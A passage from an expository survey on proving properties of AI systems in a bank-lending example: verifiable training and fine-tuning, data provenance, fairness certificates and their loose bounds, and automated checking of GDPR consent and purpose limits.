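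Leaving out the training means the proof takes much less computation. The ZKPROV paper describes a test on a laptop with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions. It reports proving times of 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the number of layers, but also gives a figure of 122 seconds in a comparison with other systems and doesn't explain the difference.

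### Tying fine-tuning to a data policy

Fine-tuning is a natural place to start proving real training for language models. It can leave the large original model fixed and change only a small added part, called an adapter (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), Akgül, Borg and colleagues prove each update to the adapter and connect the proof to a policy on data.

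The trainer first commits to a manifest that lists the data sources, their licences, the preparation steps, and a quota for each source. The proof for each training step then covers both the arithmetic and the choice of examples. A bank could require that every record have a licence for credit scoring, and that no more than 20% of the examples come from any one lender. If a batch would exceed the quota, the trainer can't produce a valid proof for that step.

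Proving a step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, so a run of 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that VeriLoRA, another system for proving this kind of fine-tuning, takes 122 to 249 seconds per step. It proposes an audit that needs less computation, in which the trainer seals a record of the run and the auditor repeats only selected steps.

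| System | What the proof establishes about training | Model tested | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | Every step used the committed data correctly | Image network, 10 million parameters | 22 minutes per step |
| ZKBoost (Melissaris and colleagues) | The model is the correct result for the committed data | 100 decision trees | About 22 minutes in total |
| Verifiable fine-tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | Every step was correct and obeyed the manifest | Adapter for a language model | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
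| ZKPROV (Namazi and colleagues) | Nothing about the steps; links the model to signed metadata | Language model, 8 billion parameters | 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, or 122 seconds, per answer |

Verifiable fine-tuning comes closest to what the bank would want, but it has two gaps. The proof starts from a public model, so it doesn't cover the data used to train that model. Also, somebody has to enter the licence in the manifest, and if the entry is wrong, the proof will show compliance with the wrong policy. Akgül and colleagues cite research that found ambiguous or missing licence information in many widely used datasets.

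### Why exclusion is harder to prove

A customer might want evidence that the bank's model did not learn from their record. Let d be that record. The claims "the training used d" and "the training did not use d" then have different forms:

∃t d ∈ Bₜ

∀t d ∉ Bₜ

One step is enough to prove that d was used, but ruling it out requires evidence about every step and everything before the run, including the data behind the starting model and any earlier experiments that helped the trainer choose settings. A proof like ZKBoost's provides much of this evidence, because the trees are built from scratch and each depends only on the committed dataset. If d isn't in that dataset, it had no part in the proved calculation, but the trainer might still have used it to decide which version of the model to keep.

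A model's parameters alone can't prove which data it was trained on, because different datasets can produce nearly the same model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show this in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, a paper on requests to remove a person's data from a trained model. They conclude that a company can offer auditable evidence only that it followed a particular procedure for removing the data.

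*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) applies a check on the procedure to a case much like the running example. A bank licenses customer data to a credit-scoring firm and later suspects that the firm also trained on records it had no right to use. If the bank gives its records to an auditor to prove this, it may itself breach data protection law. In Sharma's protocol, the bank publishes a commitment to its records before the training. The firm commits to its own dataset, proves each training step, and proves for each record whether it belongs to the bank's set, all without the auditor seeing either dataset.

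Sharma tested the protocol on credit-card data with simple statistical models. Generating the proof took up to about 3 seconds per training step, and each membership check added 4.5 milliseconds. The protocol identified every record from the bank's set and didn't wrongly flag any other. But the firm makes two kinds of commitment to its data, one for the training proof and one for the membership checks, and the protocol doesn't yet force them to contain the same records. Sharma calls this the most urgent problem to fix. The protocol also depends on the firm's cooperation, and a firm that has knowingly used stolen records has a strong reason to refuse. A refusal wouldn't by itself prove that the firm used them, although a regulator could make the proof a condition of selling the model.

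The protocol also treats the same customer's details as a different record if the firm holds them in a different format or with the income rounded. A proof that d is absent therefore does not show that the model learned nothing about the customer.

### Content credentials for outputs

The main standard for published material is content credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A content credential is a signed record attached to a file such as a photograph, a video or a document. It includes a hash of the content and can list the device or program that made the file, as well as any later edits.

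OpenAI began attaching content credentials to generated images in 2024, and Google's Pixel 10 phones began attaching them to photographs in 2025. These credentials can be wrong if the signing device is flawed. Nikon revoked its certificates in 2025 after a photographer found that one of its cameras would sign an image it hadn't taken. Screenshots don't carry credentials and many websites remove them from uploads, so a file without them may still be genuine.

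If the bank attached a credential to its decision letters, an applicant could confirm that a letter came from the bank and that nobody had altered it. The applicant would learn nothing about the data behind the decision unless the bank also included records of that data.

### A signed dataset that nobody agreed to

Suppose a company runs an app that 30,000 people use to track their household spending. It sells their payment histories to the bank without having asked them about credit scoring. The company signs the dataset and enters "model training permitted" as the licence. The bank commits to the dataset, trains a model on it and proves every step.

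All the checks succeed. The signature belongs to the company, the data are real, the training follows the published procedure, and the licence entry satisfies the policy. Sharma's check against another bank's records finds no overlap. Yet the use probably breaks the European data protection rule that organisations may process personal data only for the purposes they collected it for. No proof checker could detect this, because the specification doesn't mention the people in the dataset.

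The bank could add them. For every record d in the dataset D, it could require

contributor(d) says "d may be used to train credit models"

in Appel and Felten's sense of "says", where a signature backs the statement. The app company has no such statements, so a proof for this dataset would be impossible. But few people have a signing key of their own, and in practice the company would probably sign on their behalf after they ticked a box. The bank would then be relying on the company again, and on the tick being valid consent.

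The signatures and commitments would be more useful once the misuse came to light, because they would show who supplied the data and which dataset the bank used. If a regulator ordered the bank to remove the 30,000 records, the bank could train a new model on a new committed dataset and prove that training run instead. Proving might take another 22 minutes for decision trees, but it could take months for a network like the one in Kaizen's tests.

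## Proving that decisions are not biased

A model trained only on data that people agreed to share can still treat them unfairly. The bank's condition on approval rates addresses this by limiting the gap between two groups of applicants to 5 percentage points. But the gap depends on many decisions, so a proof about one loan can't show that the bank meets the limit. Drechsler and Plump make non-discrimination a hard rule, but this doesn't solve the problem because their program needs somebody to label each action as discriminatory or not.

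A certificate for one loan can instead refer to earlier evidence about the model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe how this works:

1. The bank commits to its model and proves to an auditor that the committed model meets the fairness condition.
2. The auditor certifies the model, for example by signing the commitment.
3. With each later decision, the bank proves that the committed model produced it from the applicant's data.

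The applicant then knows that the bank didn't switch to another model after the audit. The commitment also has to cover the cut-off score for approval. Otherwise, the bank could raise the cut-off for one group and still prove that the certified model produced every score.

### Three definitions of fairness

Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the model approves an applicant, Y = 1 that the applicant would repay, and S the applicant's group, a or b. The bank's condition is a limit on the gap in statistical parity, also called demographic parity:

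|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b)| ≤ 0.05

Here P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) is the share of group a that the model approves. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) uses the same formula with an adjustable limit θ in place of 0.05.

Equal opportunity makes the same comparison but only among applicants who would repay:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = b)|

Individual fairness requires similar people to get the same decision. For a model f and an applicant x*, it requires that

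∀x (d(x, x*) ≤ ε ⟹ f(x) = f(x*))

where d measures how different two applicants are and ε is the largest difference that still counts as similar.

To check statistical parity, the bank needs only each applicant's group and the model's decision. Equal opportunity is harder to check because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It has to estimate this or test the model on old loans, which went only to approved applicants. Individual fairness depends on how d measures the difference between two applicants, and experts may disagree about whether, say, a gap in employment should count.

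### Why the choice of measure matters

These measures can conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that for any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the loan example, p is the base rate, the share of the group who would repay. PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of approved applicants who repay. FNR (the false negative rate) is the share the model refuses among applicants who would repay, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share it approves among those who would not.

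The identity follows from counting applicants. Of N applicants, the model approves p(1 − FNR)N who repay and, for each of these, (1 − PPV)/PPV who don't. Dividing the number of approved non-payers by the number of all non-payers, (1 − p)N, gives the formula.

Suppose the model has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. (The difference is exaggerated to keep the arithmetic simple.) For 100 applicants in each group, the results are:

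| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay and approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would not repay but approved | 10 | 4 |
| Total approved | 50 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 0.20 | 4/80 = 0.05 |

In both groups, 80% of the people the model approves repay their loans, and the model approves 80% of the people who would repay. But people who would default are four times as likely to get a loan if they are in group a. No redesign can make all three rates equal across the groups while their base rates differ, unless the model approves no one who would default or no one who would repay. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem for models that give each person a risk score.

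The identity helps explain a dispute about COMPAS, the system US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims can be true if the two groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ.

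In the loan example, the gap in equal opportunity is zero, but the gap in statistical parity is 30 percentage points, six times what the bank's own condition allows. The bank could still prove that its model is perfectly fair as measured by equal opportunity. A verifier can calculate either gap but can't determine which measure to use. If the specification doesn't name the measure, the bank can pick whichever one its model passes.

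To bring the gap down to 5 points without changing group a's approvals, the bank would have to approve at least 45 people in group b, of whom at most 20 would repay. At least 25 people would get debts they couldn't pay, which is an argument for equal opportunity. But if group b repays less often because lenders have long charged it more, a measure based on repayment treats the result of past discrimination as a fair basis for new decisions. Statistical parity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on repayment.

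### A certificate for one applicant

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies individual fairness. Its measure of difference between people ignores sensitive features, such as sex and race, and gives all other features equal weight. The certificate gives an applicant a distance, ε, and anyone whose other features are within ε of the applicant's would get the same decision, regardless of sex or race. If changing only the applicant's sex would reverse the decision, no such ε exists.

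The networks they study divide the space of possible applicants into regions with flat sides, and within each region the network is a simple linear formula. To find ε, a program does the following for each combination of sensitive features:

1. It starts in the region that contains the applicant.
2. It moves outwards through the nearest side, then the next nearest, until it reaches a side where the decision changes.
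3. It records the distance from the applicant to that side.

The smallest of these distances is ε. Proving the exact distance to a side in zero knowledge takes a lot of computation, so the program measures the distance to the infinite flat surface containing that side. This surface is never farther away than the side itself, so the certified ε may be smaller than the true value but never larger.

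On a German dataset of credit applicants, generating a certificate took about 1.17 minutes per person, and each certificate was 43.5 kilobytes. But the networks were tiny. Franzese and colleagues describe one with 130 parameters and put a client's wait at about four minutes.

This kind of certificate can't detect indirect discrimination. Suppose a model has no access to race but refuses everyone from certain postcodes, where most members of one group live. Changing an applicant's race would never change the decision, so even the refused applicants could get valid certificates. A check of statistical parity would reveal the gap in approval rates between groups.

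### Checking the decisions the bank made

OATH, by Franzese and colleagues, lets a provider prove that a gap between groups is within a limit, both on test data and among the people who use the service. The provider first adjusts its model on a private dataset and proves that the gap there is at most θ. When it then answers clients' queries, each client supplies a commitment to their query, so the provider can't alter its records before the audit. At the audit, the provider proves that the gap among those clients was also at most θ and that the certified model produced the answers.

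The auditor in OATH needs proofs for only a sample of the answers, and the required sample size hardly grows with the total. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, report that OATH reduces a million proofs to 7,600. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, OATH adds about 0.23 seconds to each client's wait, and proving each query later takes 9.7 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues quote an estimated total of 115 days. OATH works with any model that scores people, provided another system can prove the model's outputs.

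This method fits the bank's condition best of those discussed here, because it measures the gap among real applicants rather than in a test set. It would also show whether the gap had grown because different people were applying. But the audit comes after the decisions, so if the gap for a quarter turns out to be 7 points, the bank has already sent the refusals. The bank also needs to know each applicant's group, which it may not be allowed to record.

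### A bound without a test set

FairZK, the system by Zhang and colleagues, calculates an upper limit on the gap from the model's weights and two kinds of population statistics, without running the model on anybody's data. For each feature, such as income, the statistics are the difference between the two groups' averages (δ) and the largest distance between any person's value and their own group's average (Δ). A census bureau might publish these figures, or a data owner can calculate them from a private dataset and prove that the calculation is correct. Unlike a test result, which applies only to the people tested, the limit applies to any population that fits the statistics.

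The simplest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight w, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The bound is

gap ≤ ¼ |Σ wᵢδᵢ| + ½ Σ |wᵢ|Δᵢ

where the sums run over the features. The first part measures how far apart the groups' averages push their scores. The factor of ¼ appears because the final conversion can never change the score by more than a quarter of the change in the total. The second part allows for individuals who are far from their group's average.

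Suppose a model uses only income, on a scale where the groups' averages differ by 0.1 and nobody is more than 0.5 from their own group's average. If the weight is 2, the bound is

¼ × 0.2 + ½ × 2 × 0.5 = 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55

The difference between the groups adds 5 points to the bound, and the allowance for individuals adds 50. The proof therefore only rules out a gap above 55 points, though the true gap may be small.

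For a network with several layers, Zhang and colleagues apply a similar bound to each layer. A layer can stretch a difference by at most a factor equal to the spectral norm of its weights, so most of the proof shows that these factors are correct. For a network with 47.3 million parameters, this took 343 seconds on one core of a laptop processor. The proof is about 1.2 gigabytes and takes 16 seconds to check.

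The allowances build up from layer to layer, so the bounds are very loose. A gap in statistical parity can't exceed 1, yet every bound that Zhang and colleagues report in their fairness tests is above 1:

| Model and dataset | Measured gap | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, income data | 0.048 | 1.17 |
| Network, income data | 0.095 | 56.99 |
| Network, income data, trained to be fairer | 0.007 | 54.79 |
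| Network, German credit data | 0.014 | 301.22 |

The logistic regression model met the bank's 5-point limit in the test, but its bound is so loose that it would hold for any model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tight bounds are an open problem. They suggest using the bound to compare models of the same design, since it fell along with the measured gap in their tests. That comparison is rough. Between the two networks for income data, the measured gap fell by more than 90% while the bound fell by about 4%.

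The formula also bounds the gap between the groups' average scores, which can differ from the gap in approval rates. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.51 and everyone in the other 0.49. The averages differ by only 0.02, but a bank that uses a cut-off of 0.5 would approve all of the first group and none of the second. Even a tight bound on the gap in average scores would therefore not prove that the bank's condition holds.

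| System | What the proof covers | Network size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof (Yadav and colleagues) | Individual fairness for one applicant | 130 parameters | About 4 minutes per applicant |
| OATH (Franzese and colleagues) | The gap in test data and among real clients | 42.5 million parameters | 9.7 seconds per query |
| FairZK (Zhang and colleagues) | An upper limit on the gap, from population statistics | 47.3 million parameters | 343 seconds, once per model |

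### Audit data that the bank hasn't seen

Luck and colleagues show that a model can be proven fair on an audit dataset its developer knows and still be unfair on new data. They therefore make the audit data independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, the bank would commit to its finished model before the auditor draws a sample of applicants. If the bank learns much about that sample during the audit, the auditor can't reuse the sample for another model. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes their protocol also has the required property in the wider population, up to a small error that the auditor can calculate.

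That error matters for a limit as narrow as 5 points. Suppose the model approves about half of each group and the auditor measures a gap of 3 points. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 4.4 points, so the true gap could well be above 5 points. To reduce the margin to 2 points, the auditor would need about 4,800 new applicants from each group. The result would also apply only to people like those in the sample, so the bank would need a new audit if it began lending in another region.

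### Checking recorded decisions with deontic logic

An auditor can also write fairness conditions in a logic and check a file of past decisions against them. Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, combine the operators for obligation and permission with operators for time, where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". For example, a refused applicant's right to appeal becomes

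□(¬approved ⟹ ◇P(appeal))

They wrote five conditions for a loan dataset and five for COMPAS, and checked them with a solver called Z3. COMPAS failed three, including a rule against labelling people as likely reoffenders because of race. The results for loans were:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The system decides every application | Satisfied |
| It approves anyone with a high enough credit score or income | Satisfied |
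| Applicants with similar credit scores and incomes get the same decision | Not satisfied |
| It doesn't base decisions on sex | Not satisfied |
| Refused applicants can eventually appeal | Satisfied |

Priya T.V. and Rao conclude that neither system is ethical, but note that their results describe example datasets, not systems in use. The solver checks only the recorded decisions, not the model that produced them.

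The results also depend on how each condition is written. The first condition requires the system to approve or not approve each applicant, which any system does. The third is a version of individual fairness, but any fixed cut-off is likely to violate it. If the bank approves people with a credit score of 650 and refuses those with 649, two nearly identical applicants get different decisions whatever their sex. The data for the last condition marks "can appeal" as true for exactly the applicants the system refused, so the check couldn't expose a bank that hears no appeals.

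The condition about sex has a more serious problem. In the formula, "considers sensitive attributes" stands for the applicant being female:

¬P(female ⟹ approved)

By the definition of permission in standard deontic logic, this is the same as O¬(female ⟹ approved). An "if" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so the formula means

O(female ∧ ¬approved)

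The formula means that every applicant ought to be a woman whom the bank refuses. A fair bank would fail this condition, so failing it is not evidence that a system based its decisions on sex. The solver can't detect that the formula differs from the English sentence, so an auditor would have to find the difference by reading the formula or trying it on simple cases.

The third condition is still useful as a search tool. When it fails, the solver can return a pair of similar applicants with different outcomes, and a loan officer can look into why.

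### Language models and free-form actions

All these methods assume a model with a fixed list of inputs and a yes-or-no output. The bank's agent may instead use a language model that reads a letter from the applicant, asks questions and writes a reply. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains why bounds calculated from weights don't work here. The calculations don't scale to such large models, they lose too much precision, and outsiders have no access to the weights of the leading commercial models. Some failures are also inevitable with so many possible inputs, so *Lumos* certifies how often a model behaves well across a defined range of prompts.

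*Lumos* is a programming language for defining that range. A certificate takes three steps:

1. A program draws N prompts independently at random from the defined range.
2. It runs the model on each prompt and counts the acceptable results.
3. A standard statistical formula turns the count into an interval that contains the true rate with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

For example, the method showed with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a set of adversarial prompts.

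The same method can test counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision stay the same when only a sensitive attribute changes. The bank could generate random pairs of applications that are identical except for a name that suggests the applicant's sex. If the agent made the same decision on both applications in each of 1,000 pairs, the bank could say with 95% confidence that changing the name alters at most 0.37% of decisions. This is strong evidence, but it still allows for some altered decisions and applies only to applications like those generated, whereas a proof about every possible application would rule out any altered decision.

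Two results from 2026 add guarantees while a model is running. *COFT* (2026) changes how a language model chooses each token, so that its choices stay stable when a sensitive attribute changes. The method needs no retraining but slows the model. The guarantee holds on average over many cases and assumes that new cases resemble those used to set the method up. *COFT* warns users not to mistake it for "total immunity from bias", particularly if the cases change.

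A guarantee for each token is also much weaker than one for a whole letter. If each token had an independent 1% chance of changing with the applicant's sex, about 95% of 300-token letters would contain at least one change. Most changes would be harmless, but one could turn "approved" into "refused".

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) is about language models that score or rank things, and it mentions assessing loan applicants as a possible use. Its method guarantees that any bias above a certain size will be indistinguishable from noise in the scores. This covers biases that nobody has thought of, since the method doesn't depend on listing every source, but noise can also decide the outcome for an applicant close to the cut-off.

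An agent can also treat people unequally before it reaches a decision. *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (Belle, 2023) restates the usual definitions of fairness for agents that plan a series of actions. Its logic separates what is true from what the agent knows. Under one definition, the agent must not learn a loan applicant's sex at any point in the plan. Under another, the plan must still lead to a loan if the applicant's recorded sex is changed. A designer could enforce the first by keeping the recorded sex out of everything the agent reads. But in this logic an agent knows only what follows from its information, and a language model can guess someone's sex from a first name without any rule linking the two.

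Some unequal treatment is easy to measure because it appears in the agent's traces. The bank could record how often the agent asks each group for extra payslips, or how long each group waits, and apply the 5-point limit to payslip requests as well as approvals. It is harder to check whether the agent writes more coldly to one group, because a person or another model first has to judge the tone of each letter.

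## Proving that a person consented

An auditor can count approvals and payslip requests in the bank's own files. Consent is harder to check because the bank has only a record of what the applicant did, such as ticking a box on a form. Consent is valid only if the applicant also knew what the box meant and was free to leave it empty, and the record doesn't prove either.

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires any organisation that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. A bank that relies on consent to use a customer's data therefore can't defend that use unless it has a record showing that the customer gave valid consent.

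### When recorded consent is in force

Let u be a use of data (such as reading a credit file), r the recipient and p the purpose. Recorded consent is in force at time t if the person granted it at or before t and hasn't withdrawn it since:

∃g (g ≤ t ∧ grant(u, r, p, g) ∧ ¬∃w (g < w ≤ t ∧ withdraw(u, r, p, w)))

The bank's agent can prove this from a register of grants and withdrawals, provided the register is complete and up to date.

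Suppose the applicant already has an account at the bank, and these events follow:

- Day 1: the bank records the payments in the applicant's account.
- Day 10: the applicant consents to the use of the payments and a credit file for assessing a loan.
- Day 11: the bank receives the credit file.
- Day 12: the agent reads the payments and the file.
- Day 20: the applicant withdraws consent.
- Day 22: the agent reads both again.

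By the definition above, the agent had consent on day 12 but not on day 22. However, the definition ignores when the bank collected the data. Robol, Breaux and colleagues (2022), in *Consent verification monitoring*, treat collection and later access as separate events and let both grants and withdrawals be retroactive or not. A retroactive grant covers data that the organisation already holds, while a non-retroactive one covers only data it collects afterwards. A retroactive withdrawal closes off data already held, while a non-retroactive one only stops new collection. If c is the day the bank collected the data, the four combinations give different verdicts:

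| Grant | Withdrawal | Condition for access on day t | Day 12 | Day 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-retroactive | Non-retroactive | g ≤ c < w | File only | File only |
| Retroactive | Non-retroactive | g ≤ t and c < w | Both | Both |
| Non-retroactive | Retroactive | g ≤ c and t < w | File only | Neither |
| Retroactive | Retroactive | g ≤ t < w | Both | Neither |

The simple definition matches the last row. Even a retroactive withdrawal affects only later access, so it doesn't make the reading on day 12 a violation.

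Robol and colleagues interpret the GDPR as letting an organisation keep using data it collected before a withdrawal, which is doubtful. Under Article 7, which Advisera's *EU GDPR Chapter 2 Article 7* reproduces, withdrawal doesn't affect the lawfulness of earlier processing. This protects the reading on day 12 but doesn't clearly protect the one on day 22, so the bank would be safer treating every withdrawal as retroactive.

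In the proposed monitoring system, a program compares each request for data with the person's consent history and can refuse the request. For trusted services that read the database directly, it can detect violations afterwards in the log. One valid consent is enough to authorise access, so people who withdraw one of several may be surprised that access can continue. If the applicant consented separately to the use of "financial records" and "the credit file", withdrawing the first consent leaves the second in force, and the agent may still read the file.

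Changing what a term means can also make an old consent appear to cover more than the person agreed to. In one of the paper's examples, an app asks for consent to collect "location" when the term covers only the position it gets from the mobile network. The company later adds Bluetooth tracking. If it files Bluetooth data under "location", everyone who consented earlier will appear to have agreed to Bluetooth tracking too. To avoid this, the company has to keep the old term's original meaning and create a broader category that covers both kinds of data.

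On a laptop, checking one person's consent took 2.7 seconds after a simulated 90 days of history and 6.7 seconds after a year. At 6.7 seconds per check, a bank with a million customers would need about 78 laptops running day and night to check everyone daily. Robol and colleagues suggest repeating a check only when somebody grants or withdraws consent or the organisation changes its policy. This would also be better for an applicant who withdraws consent in the morning, since a nightly check could come too late.

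### Checking the design of a consent system

A register of consents is only as good as the system that fills it. Pardo and Le Métayer (2024), in *Model-Checking the Implementation of Consent*, used a model checker to examine two designs written in TLA+, a language for describing systems that engineers at Amazon and Microsoft have used. Both designs rely on machine-readable policies. A policy states the type of data, who may collect them, for which purposes, until when, and who else may receive them. A person's device releases data only if

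p_c ⊑ p_s

where p_c is the collector's policy, p_s is the person's own, and ⊑ means "is at least as restrictive as". For example, "special offers until June" is within "special offers or research until December".

In the design for cookie banners, the website sends its policy to the browser, which compares it with the user's policy and releases the cookie only if the comparison succeeds. Bluetooth tracking doesn't allow such an exchange, because a phone broadcasts its address and any receiver in range can record it. A shopping centre that tracks visitors would therefore publish its policy in a public repository. The visitor's phone would download the policies from the repository, select the acceptable ones and broadcast them with its address. The shopping centre's receiver would have to discard any address that arrives without a matching policy.

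The model checker verified that, in both designs, a collector holds data only under a policy at least as restrictive as the person's own, and never receives data from a device that hasn't first received a policy from that collector. The check took less than 10 seconds, but the model contained only one person, one item of data, two collectors and three policies. Larger models had too many states to check. Pardo and Le Métayer expect the results to hold for larger models too, since consent for one item doesn't affect another, but they have not proved this.

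The result also covers only receivers that run the specified program, and a shopping centre could install one that keeps every address. The study's version of informed consent is the property about receiving a policy first. It requires the policy to reach the person's device, but nobody has to read it.

### What the GDPR requires of consent

Under the GDPR, consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, explain what a consent form must do to meet these conditions. Consent is unambiguous only if the person takes a clear positive step, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count. It is specific if it relates to a particular purpose, which rules out blanket permission. To be informed, the person has to know who will use the data and why. Refusing has to be a real option, and withdrawing has to be as easy as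 agreeing.

A machine can check some of this. The table starts with the requirement that is easiest to automate.

| Requirement | What a program can check | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | The box was empty until somebody ticked it | That the person meant to tick it |
| Specific | Each purpose has its own box | That the stated purpose is narrow enough |
| Informed | The form names the organisation, the purposes and the right to withdraw | That the person read and understood it |
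| Freely given | The form has a way to refuse | That refusing would have cost the person nothing |

Lenders have particular difficulty proving that consent was freely given, because somebody who needs money may agree to anything. According to the DPO Centre's text of *Recital 43*, the GDPR presumes that consent isn't freely given if a contract is conditional on it but could be carried out without it. The European Commission gives the example of a film service that asks customers about their political beliefs. They may think they have to answer to see the films.

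If the data are necessary for the loan, the bank may not need consent. *Conditions for Valid Consent*, guidance from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), lists six lawful grounds for using personal data, including consent and performance of a contract. The bank might rely on the contract to read the credit file and ask for consent only for optional uses, such as training a model on the applicant's payments. A certificate would then have to specify which ground applies to each use.

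The design of a form also affects how many people agree. In an experiment with 40 people, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the opt-out button from the first page of a cookie notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Offering more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The log entry "accepted" is the same whether a person wanted to accept or couldn't find the button to refuse. The bank should therefore keep a copy of the form each applicant saw, or at least a hash of it, so that somebody can later examine the form as well as the click.

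### COSMIC's rules for consent forms

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, automated this kind of examination. Their system, COSMIC, checks web forms, such as those for newsletters or product demonstrations, in four steps:

1. A language model reads a website's privacy policy and lists the purposes for which the site relies on consent.
2. An AI agent browses the site to find the forms that ask for this consent.
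3. Language models help to turn each form into facts, such as "item 4 is a checkbox" and "item 4 is selected".
4. A program applies rules to the facts and reports any violations.

The rules are in Datalog, a simple logic language that derives new facts from known ones. Legal experts helped translate the GDPR's requirements into nine rules, which COSMIC uses to detect seven types of violation. It reports a pre-ticked box if an item represents consent and is already selected. It reports bundled purposes if a single item covers more than one category of purpose, as when one tick accepts both a privacy policy and marketing emails. It reports missing withdrawal information if no text on the form mentions withdrawing consent.

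COSMIC analysed 5,823 websites and 3,598 forms, and Li and colleagues report 3,384 violations across 94.1% of the forms. Since 3,384 is 94.1% of 3,598, this figure seems to count forms with at least one defect. Many forms had several:

| Defect | Share of forms |
|---|---|
| No withdrawal information | 89.6% |
| Organisation not named | 12.2% |
| Bundled purposes | 12.1% |
| Purpose not specified | 7.9% |
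| Pre-ticked box | 1.4% |
| Opt-out wording | 0.6% |

The headline figure therefore depends heavily on the rule that the form itself must mention withdrawal. A site that explains withdrawal only in its privacy policy fails.

To measure COSMIC's accuracy, two of the researchers checked 150 forms by hand. On average across the seven types of violation, COSMIC detected 98.6% of the violations and correctly cleared 99.1% of the cases without one. But three of the types occurred only once in the sample, so a perfect score on those means little. COSMIC found 12 of the 13 pre-ticked boxes, missing one that the site had marked as selected in a non-standard way. It also mistook a newsletter's list of topics for several separate purposes. These errors occurred when COSMIC turned forms into facts. COSMIC took an average of 20 minutes per website. Finding and extracting the forms took about 18 minutes,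 and running the Datalog rules took about 0.2 seconds.

A form that breaks one of these rules gives the bank good reason to doubt the consent it collected, but a form that passes may still produce invalid consent. COSMIC's rule on genuine choice requires only a recognised way of agreeing, such as a checkbox or an instruction to click a button. A lender could reject every applicant who leaves the box empty and still pass. Any text about withdrawal that the system can read satisfies the rule on withdrawal, but of the 51 sampled forms that included this information, 10 put it in small type, in faint colours or away from the request. COSMIC also can't check whether a website respects people's choices after they submit the form.

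### Whether an action serves a purpose

The definition of recorded consent represents purpose only by the letter p. Most formal policies similarly treat purpose as a label with no meaning of its own, which *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) calls one of the field's most serious problems. Robol and colleagues represent a purpose by the recipient's role, such as "advertiser". If the bank did this, any program with the role "loan assessor" would satisfy the condition on purpose, whatever it did with the file.

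In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) argue that an action is for a purpose if the agent chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. The same action can therefore be for different purposes in different plans, and it can be for a purpose even if the plan fails.

The main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. US law lets the physician send a patient's record to the practice for treatment, but not merely for profit. In the model, the physician can diagnose the patient directly from the X-ray 90% of the time. Otherwise the practice has to analyse it, and succeeds 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12, and each step of delay multiplies this by a factor γ < 1.

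If the X-ray is clear, an immediate diagnosis is worth 12, but sending the record away first reduces the value to 12γ. Nobody planning only for treatment would do that, so a log showing a clear X-ray followed by a referral proves a violation. If the X-ray is unclear, the referral is part of the best plan for treatment. It is also part of the best plan for profit, because the practice earns money from each referral. The log is the same for either purpose, so an auditor can't tell which one the physician had.

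In general, let B be the set of behaviours that could result from the best plans for purpose p. If the logged behaviour is not in B, the agent wasn't planning for p. This proves that it violated a rule that allows data to be used only for p, or complied with a rule that forbids using them for p. If the behaviour is in B, the log doesn't show whether the agent was planning for p, so it can't prove whether the agent followed either rule. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider it "practically impossible" to prove compliance with an "only for" rule, though they note that an agent whose behaviour is in B is at least behaving as if it complied.

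Suppose the bank may use account payments only to assess loans. If its agent looks up an applicant's travel spending after refusing the loan, no plan for assessing the loan explains this, so the log proves a violation. If the agent looks before deciding, the bank might be assessing the loan or preparing to sell travel insurance. The method also assumes that the agent plans perfectly. A language model might open an irrelevant file because it planned badly, and the audit would wrongly treat this as use for another purpose.

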